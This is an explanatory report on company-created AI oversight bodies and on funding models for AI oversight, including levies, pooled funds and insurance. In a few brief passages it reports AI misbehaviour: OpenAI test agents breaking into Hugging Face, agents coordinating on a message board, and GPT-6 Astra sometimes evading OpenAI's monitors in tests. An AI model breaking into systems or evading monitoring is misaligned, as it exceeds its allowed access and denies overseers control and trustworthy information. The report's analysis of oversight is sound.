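Several technology companies have set up their own boards, committees or trusts and promised to obey them, or at least to listen to them. The company usually chooses the first members, pays for their work and writes their rules. If the members refuse something that managers badly want, the managers may be able to ignore them, replace them or shut the body down.

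The table compares six of these bodies. It includes the bodies at Axon and Meta because their disagreements with management happened in public, although Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, not frontier models, and Meta's board rules on social media posts.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who can change or end it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board, as of 2023 | The sitting directors | The sitting directors | Anything the company does, if necessary by dismissing its chief executive |
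| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit's board | The same board, within limits agreed with two states | Model releases |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | A large majority of shareholders | Nothing directly, but it can elect most of the company's directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, whom Meta appoints | Meta, if it stops adding money | Meta's decisions on individual posts |
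| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Axon | Nothing |
| Google's external council of 2019 | Google | Google | Nothing |

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than any of the others. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, the non-profit's board kept control, and investors had no vote on its members.

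On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure had put that sale in doubt. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

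People still disagree about whether the directors had good reason to remove Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. In May 2026, Tasha McCauley, one of the dismissed directors, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She accused Altman of creating a "culture of lying" and of being dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to SarkariForms. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. An expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said a non-profit's board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been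 right in 2023.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Employees may have signed the letter without thinking the directors were wrong about him. One witness testified that, as she understood it at the time, bringing Altman back was the best way to keep OpenAI from collapsing. The directors also gave staff and investors very little explanation, and a better prepared board might have kept more support. Still, an AI company loses most of its value if its researchers leave, so an overseer that wants to refuse something important has to persuade them as well.

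### What two attorneys general required

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off the company's effort to restructure. Meanwhile, in May 2024, OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September, as Peters reported for The Verge, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee that could delay releases. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

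OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. But OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions, and these matter most for oversight:

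- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the non-profit. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
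- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the non-profit's board.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.

These conditions give the committee firmer legal support than an ordinary company rule would. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. However, the memorandum requires only advance notice to the attorney general before a material change to the committee's powers. If OpenAI tried to narrow those powers, the state could argue that the rest of the agreement forbids it, but a court might have to decide.

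The people who hold these powers are less independent of the company than their formal powers suggest. In late 2025 every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and advocates who had campaigned against the original plan, noted that shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group also worried about the non-profit's financial incentive. The non-profit received about 26 percent of the company and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so a committee that delays a profitable model could cost its parent organisation money.

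Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial is some evidence against this. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported him saying that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't say which models were delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays hurt the company's business or were only short waits for paperwork.

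### The committee after the July break-in

The committee could arguably have intervened in the tests that went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because its written powers cover "model development" as well as releases. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

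Everything the public knows about the committee's response comes from the company. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the investigation, that managers were briefing it regularly on new security controls, and that they would review the results with it afterwards. When Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's risk policy, a company spokesperson mentioned the committee but did not answer the question. In its main public account of the incident, in August, OpenAI explained new rules on who may stop or restart a test but did not mention the committee.

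On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. The company had delayed parts of the model's development for several weeks but now considered its safeguards good enough. It released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, described Astra as better behaved than its predecessor but acknowledged that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. When instructed in tests to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

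Neither document mentions the committee. Managers normally brief it before a major release, so it may well have examined all this and agreed, but a reader cannot tell whether it approved the release, objected or asked for changes. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't clarify the committee's role either, because CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the delay only as the company's own choice.

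The committee also seems understaffed. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well. But a committee without its own staff depends on what company employees tell it, and it has lost the team dedicated to catastrophic risks.

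OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the non-profit's board, and by September it had not done so. The two new directors it appointed in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to appear on its website.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic instead gave outsiders influence over who runs the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect directors. The number it may elect has grown over time and is now a majority of the seven-member board. The trustees are not employees or investors, and they choose their own successors. Trustees have included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court.

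Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly block the release of a model. According to Anthropic, it selects directors and advises the company on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce the risks. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could say so privately and later choose directors who agreed with them. Those directors could then overrule or replace the chief executive. This may work well against a slow drift away from the company's mission, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a release that is only days away.

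When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as those powers grew. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable because trustees who answer to nobody could do harm. But it means that enough investors could remove the trust if they lost patience with it.

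Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its "near-total opacity". They note that trustees serve only one-year terms and that Anthropic has not published the trust's governing agreement. Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board and recommend something like it for AI companies, so they are not neutral. But they are right about the secrecy, which also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the trustees have ever opposed management.

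Anthropic's planned stock market listing could reveal how large a majority of shareholders it would take to weaken the trust. A company that lists in the United States normally has to publish its charter, which should include that figure. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft registration statement with the American securities regulator by early June 2026, and in October Rosenbacke and colleagues described the company as still preparing to list.

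A listing would also bring in shareholders who never chose this arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result. If the trust's directors held back a lucrative model and the share price fell, those investors would have a reason to organise against the trust. Anthropic has reportedly been preparing to give its founders shares with extra votes, which they could use to block such a campaign. The trust would then be safer from outside shareholders but more dependent on the goodwill of the managers it is meant to restrain.

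### Meta's board wins the small cases

Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer public record. Meta created it after a series of scandals over what the company allowed on Facebook and Instagram. Users or Meta can refer a disputed post, and a panel of outside lawyers, journalists and academics decides whether it should stay up. Meta must obey unless that would break the law. The panel can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations.

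Meta pays the Oversight Board's members through an irrevocable trust, which funds a separate company that runs the board. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the money runs out, only Meta has added more, and Meta appoints the trustees. In 2024 the board's staff learned that some of them would lose their jobs.

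By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is the board's own count, and "in part" could cover anything from minor changes to nearly full adoption. A board that wants a high adoption rate can also recommend things that Meta was likely to do anyway.

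A case from Cambodia shows the limits of the board's binding power. In a video streamed on Facebook in January 2023, the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, a step that would have brought it into conflict with the Cambodian government.

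In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to delay them. Meta had let the board overrule it on individual posts, which matter little to its profits, but had kept control of the rules that apply to billions of posts.

An AI company could easily make the same bargain. It might let an outside panel rule on whether a chatbot should have refused a user's request, but keep for itself the decisions on what to train and when to release it. Such a panel would help users but would do little about the dangers that frontier oversight is mainly for.

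### Two advisory boards that collapsed

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, and for a while the company took its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it.

A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never reviewed this much larger plan, and members who heard about it shortly before the announcement had urged Axon not to go ahead. Nine board members, a large majority, resigned within days. Axon paused the project at about the same time and later set up a new advisory council.

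The board had no legal power, but its members' resignations made headlines and, along with the wider public outcry, may have helped to stop the drones. However, members who resign give up their seats, so they can apply this pressure only once, and the company can then choose more agreeable replacements.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who headed a drone company, and another member declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it could disagree with anyone. Google was not punishing the council for an unwelcome finding,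 so the case is poor evidence that companies silence their critics. But the council had no charter or fixed terms that would have made Google hesitate to close it.

### Evaluators with an employee's pass

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that when Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access in September 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

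An embedded evaluator would avoid some of the problems METR had during its six-day review at OpenAI. Someone with an employee's pass could read the test logs before anything had gone wrong and ask nearby staff what an alert meant. They might have heard about the agents' message board in May.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to putting permanent evaluators inside a company than its work at OpenAI did, but it lasts only eight weeks. None of the deadlines the White House published in December requires a company to admit permanent evaluators.

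Even employee-level access leaves out most of what an overseer would need in a dispute. An ordinary employee can't publish an internal finding without permission or halt a training run that their boss wants to continue, and they can lose their job. Unless the companies add to it, an outsider with this access could see a great deal but couldn't act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same complaint about present arrangements, in which outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

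A contract could provide part of what is missing by fixing the evaluator's term at two years, letting the company remove information only for security or trade secrets, and allowing the evaluator to announce an unresolved objection at any time, even if the details stay confidential. Such announcements would do the company little harm unless it was ignoring a warning. Directors, regulators and the company's own staff would know that somebody inside had tried to stop a release, even though the announcement could not stop it.

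Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also come to think like them. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

### Are company bodies better than nothing?

The first argument for such a body is that it can act quickly. Yoshino and Lemos agree with Amodei that legislation is essential but slow, and that companies move on to the next generation of technology before lawmakers have dealt with the last. A committee can ask for more data and delay a model in the same week. It can also see information that no regulator has the right to demand. The American government's testing centre has no power to hold back a release, so if Kolter's committee did delay two models, it used a power that the centre lacks.

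Company bodies can also change decisions without a confrontation. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of stops. By that standard, the many informal delays Kolter mentioned could matter more than his two formal ones. The same goes for Axon's decision on facial recognition, which meant giving up a possible product and got far less news coverage than the resignations.

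The argument that a company can't do this is that such bodies last only while they agree with management or disagree about something small. OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days of making the most important decision open to them, which was to fire the chief executive. Axon followed its board's advice on facial recognition, but later announced Taser-equipped drones after the board had voted against a much smaller trial. Meta removes the posts its Oversight Board tells it to remove, but makes its own choices about policy. A company can also point to its overseers when lawmakers ask whether it needs regulating, and a weak committee is worse than none if it delays a law that would have created a strong regulator.

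That last danger is hard to measure, because nobody knows which laws would have passed otherwise. Delaware and California offer a partial remedy. OpenAI created its committee itself, but the committee became harder to abolish when public officials with the power to block a deal wrote it into their conditions. Officials rarely get such an opportunity, but they could ask for the same thing when a company needs their approval for a merger or restructuring. They could also ask for the committee to have its own staff, which the two states did not clearly secure. Their agreement entitles the non-profit to reasonable resources from the company but does not specify how many people should work for the committee.

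### What six cases can show

Six bodies are too few for any firm conclusion. Only two, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Axon in 2022, openly opposed their chief executive on something he cared strongly about, and both lost. But even if such bodies won half their serious disputes, they would lose two in a row a quarter of the time.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because newspapers report a board's public breakup but may never learn of a board that quietly talked managers out of a bad idea. The bodies that have survived are hard to judge too. Anthropic's trust, for example, has never visibly had a dispute, so its public record doesn't show whether it could win one.

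The cases show how companies get around an overseer. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Axon announced a bigger project than the one its board had rejected, and Google closed its council. A legal right to halt a release would not have prevented any of these actions, and OpenAI's directors lost even though they had stronger rights than that.

Better evidence would be a case in which overseers refused the company something at real financial cost to it, managers obeyed, and the overseers kept their posts. OpenAI's committee may already have provided such a case by delaying two models. If the company's first annual public report named those models and explained why each was delayed, for how long, and what changed before release, outsiders could begin to judge whether the committee can refuse OpenAI anything important.

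## Who should pay for AI oversight, and how can the money be protected?

OpenAI's safety committee, the American testing centre and METR have very different powers, but each needs funding for staff and computing time. A funder who dislikes an overseer's findings can weaken it by cutting its funding, without overruling or dismissing anyone. The table compares seven ways of funding oversight.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast | Whose favour the reviewer must keep |
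|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature | Within a year, or at once if a budget lapses | Ministers and budget committees |
| Levy on the industry | The legislature, or the official who approves the rate | Usually within a year | The official who approves the rate |
| Pooled fund | The companies, if they joined voluntarily | At the next contribution | The fund's managers |
| Fee paid by the developer | The developer | At the next contract | The developer |
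| Endowment | Falling markets, or a law that takes the money back | Usually slowly | The trustees |
| Philanthropy | The donors | When the grant ends | The donors |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, by changing insurer | At renewal, usually yearly | The insurer |

A yearly appropriation keeps an overseer answerable to elected politicians, but they may not give it much money. CAISSI gets about $10 million a year. American agencies that rely on appropriations may also have to send staff home when Congress misses a budget deadline, as happened in autumn 2025, when a shutdown lasted 43 days. If a centre had 30 days to test a model before release, a shutdown that long could take up the whole testing period.

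### A regulator with its own income

Congress tried to avoid these problems when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to protect borrowers from abusive lenders. It let the bureau's director request money each quarter from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, instead of voting on the bureau's budget every year. The cap on these requests started at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, or $598 million, and rose over time (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress wanted to protect such regulators from "the chaos and politicking" of yearly budgets, according to Covington's *What's Next for CFPB After Big Beautiful Funding Cuts* (2025).

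Payday lenders sued, arguing that the Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them, seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law counts as an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and what an agency may spend it on. Congress could probably give an AI testing centre a permanent income in the same way.

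But the arrangement depended on the director wanting the money. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, the bureau's acting head. Vought wanted to close the bureau. Within days he told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve, and he ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work.

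Congress then cut the bureau's maximum income. The House voted to lower the cap from 12 to 5 percent, and a Senate committee tried to cut it to zero, according to Moran and Feighery (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the zero cap did not belong in a budget bill. The final law, which Trump signed in July, set the cap at 6.5 percent, reducing the 2025 maximum from $823 million to $446 million. Because it was a budget bill, the law needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

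Vought still requested no money, and the administration defended this with a legal argument. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Federal Reserve had been paying out more in interest than it took in since 2022, so Justice Department lawyers argued that it had no earnings to share. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this in December 2025 as a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the court reasoned that the bureau had created the shortfall itself by choosing not to ask for money. PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order* reported that Vought requested $145 million in January 2026, his first request in eleven months as acting director.

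The money kept the bureau open but did not ensure that Vought would spend it on inspections. By June 2026 the bureau had stopped examining financial companies other than banks, and Vought was citing the smaller budget as a reason to cut staff, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) reported that he wanted to cut about half of the remaining employees. An appeals court sent that plan back to Jackson without deciding how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created.

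In September a federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt the CFPB's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, becoming the third judge to reach a similar conclusion, according to Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have proposed restoring the money and locking it in. But a later Congress can change an ordinary law, so the lock would last only as long as there were enough votes to keep it.

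For an AI body, the law could make the transfer automatic, so that no director has to request it, and set a minimum amount as well as a maximum. It should also specify who may sue if the money stops. The bureau's employees sued through their union, and the government disputed their right to sue. The law could also require a minimum number of tests each year, to make it harder for a hostile director to collect the money and do nothing.

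### The levy that followed Enron

A levy on industry is another way to avoid yearly budget votes. The United States introduced one for audit regulation after the energy company Enron, which had hidden much of its debt, collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board's inspectors re-examine a sample of the audits. Most of the board's funding comes from a levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Companies have a strong reason to pay the levy, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company that is behind on its payments. The audit firms contribute little, so the board does not lose income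 when it criticises one of them.

The inspectors still reported major deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They choose risky audits to review, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But two decades of inspection do not seem to have fixed a system in which companies pick their auditors.

The levy has not protected the board from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian kept the measure out of the law that also cut the CFPB's income. That July the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC then appointed new leaders and cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent, to $362 million, though the levy stayed in place.

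Companies that pay a levy may gain a say in how the regulator works. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing. Congress must renew these fees every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate terms that include review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline more often had safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. An AI levy would be safer if it were permanent and developers could not negotiate review deadlines.

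### A stockbrokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would get most of its money from industry. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* argues that the body would need a lot of money to attract first-rate staff and buy enough computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would consult developers about its tests at first, but would later write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the danger became serious enough.

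Hassabis models his proposed body on FINRA, which American brokers generally have to belong to if they want to do business with the public, so they can't leave over a decision they dislike. Participation in his body would be voluntary at first, and a developer that disliked its first findings could withdraw its models and its money. The body would therefore have the most reason to please its largest members while it was writing its first standards.

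Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That would remove the dependence on volunteers but put the agency under the president's control.

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they raise five questions about its design:

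- **Independence.** FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too.
- **National security.** A body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would have to be secret.
- **Legitimacy.** Other countries may not trust standards from an American body that the industry funds, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
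- **Access and talent.** The body needs a guaranteed right to see models, and it has to recruit from a small pool of experts.
- **Measurement.** Existing tests are too immature to support a confident certificate.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by who pays for it. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take only neutral money, none of it from AI companies. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. This seems sensible, because writing standards costs far less than testing large models and a modest public grant might cover it. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from, and evaluators who rely on the companies' tools still need to know that those tools work.

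They also want companies to promise, in the same agreement, several years of funding and access to their models, including those used only internally. A company then couldn't keep funding an evaluator, and taking credit for it, while quietly reducing its access. But a company that breaks the agreement could withdraw both at once. It would be safer for companies to pay several years of funding in advance to a third party. If a company then refused access, the evaluator should be allowed to keep the funding and disclose the refusal publicly.

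### Licensing private verifiers

Some reformers would rather have several private verifiers compete for developers' business under government licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets*. It argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules and so hand the job to outside standards organisations, even though the rules involve value judgements that elected politicians should make, such as how much risk to accept for a more efficient economy. Under the proposed scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve them and charge developers for the service.

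Dean Ball, who has advocated a similar system, compares it to bank supervision. In his version, developers choose whether to join, and those that meet a verifier's standards get protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Supporters expect competing verifiers to improve their methods faster than a government agency could. The government can take away a verifier's licence if it becomes too lenient. Fathom, a non-profit that supports the idea, argues that verifiers stay honest because they face this penalty when their work "does not hold up in the field".

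*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes two state efforts to put the idea into law. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but will not fully protect it.

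The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with bipartisan support, would create a national system that requires a developer to hire a licensed verifier if, over the previous three years, the developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that was enough.

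Under the bill, a verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The bill went to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both it and Obernolte's smaller bill will lapse if they don't pass before the present Congress ends.

The bill does less to prevent financial conflicts of interest. It also requires a yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety rules, and it bars them from tying the auditor's pay to the result. For licensed verifiers, it leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. But even a verifier on a fixed fee needs the developer to hire it again, and competition usually gives customers, in this case developers, more of what they want.

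Revoking licences will be a weak remedy if the government has to wait for a disaster first. If a lenient verifier let the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 percent. The government would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in a decade, even though the yearly risk had grown fivefold.

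Under the bill, the department could catch bad verifiers earlier by ordering extra assessments to check their findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of these checks, and New York's consumer department showed that an agency may make little use of a power it is not required to use. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade firms to take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them, but it means a careless verifier would risk only its licence.

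Weil objects that a government able to police verifiers would have enough expertise to do the verifying itself, so it would have little reason to hire private ones. This is a fair point about expertise, but a department that repeated a fifth of the verifiers' tests, as with the backchecks in Gujarat, would need far fewer staff than one that ran them all.

### Paying into one fund

A pooled fund would take the choice of reviewer away from the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies at the top of that range would provide $250 million a year, almost three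 times UK AISI's budget.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also assign assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could provide the initial funding.

The formula would need some work because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending and could pay much less than a rival that builds its own data centres. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending avoids this problem because it counts money spent on developing, training and testing AI, however a company records it in its accounts. At a rate of 0.05 percent, a developer that spent $10 billion in a year by that definition would owe $5 million.

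A voluntary fund would also have the same weakness as Hassabis's standards body, since a company could stop contributing after a harsh report. A law could make the payments compulsory. Assessors would then depend mainly on the fund's managers, and if the companies appointed those managers, they would indirectly regain much of the influence they had given up.

### Could insurers do the job?

Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. Unlike a verifier on a fixed fee, an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk in either direction. If it underestimates the risk, it pays more in claims than it expected, and if it overestimates the risk, it loses the customer to a competitor. It also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer after it sells the policy, and it can make cover conditional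 on the developer fixing a problem.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could start fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safe one. But frontier AI can harm people who never chose to use it, as Hugging Face found, so customers put less pressure on developers to make it safe.

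The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge models itself. Policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would make the insurer reassess the risk.

### The losses too large to insure

Insurers have much less reason to worry about a loss that is larger than they could ever pay. Suppose an insurer has sold $10 billion of cover to a developer whose models carry two risks:

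| Risk | Yearly chance | Total harm | Average yearly harm | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattack | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The catastrophe does 100 times as much harm on average, but both risks cost the insurer the same. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it, even though it would prevent ten times that much harm.

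Weil accepts that insurance premiums will not reflect extreme risks properly, and would keep public oversight for them. He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. Better containment during tests, for example, would have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in and might also prevent something much worse. His argument probably holds for many cyber risks but less so for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic might never cause a small claim that would alert its insurer to the danger.

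One way to cover larger losses is to make every developer share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every American reactor owner contributes if a nuclear accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers. This system can raise about $16 billion in total, whereas Fukushima has cost Japan well over $100 billion. Even if the contributions fell short, sharing the cost would give each AI developer a reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

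Trout (2024) would have the government insure AI disasters directly and charge developers premiums based on their risk, so that safer developers paid less. But the officials who set the premiums would need to understand the models, and developers would lobby them for lower premiums. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another option, the catastrophe bond. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose it if a defined disaster happens. The money is certain to be there, but it covers only as much as investors are willing to lose. The public can also use the interest that investors demand to estimate the risk.

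### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers may not price even the smaller risks well. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that the American government had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market. It expected insurers to find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

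The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry instead of its security. They relied on questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Few companies reported attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems and prefer regulation that requires audits and incident reports.

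Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and that they could charge more when an AI model is hard to assess. An insurer with one frontier developer as a customer could also station a team there all year, whereas a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to inspect each of them closely.

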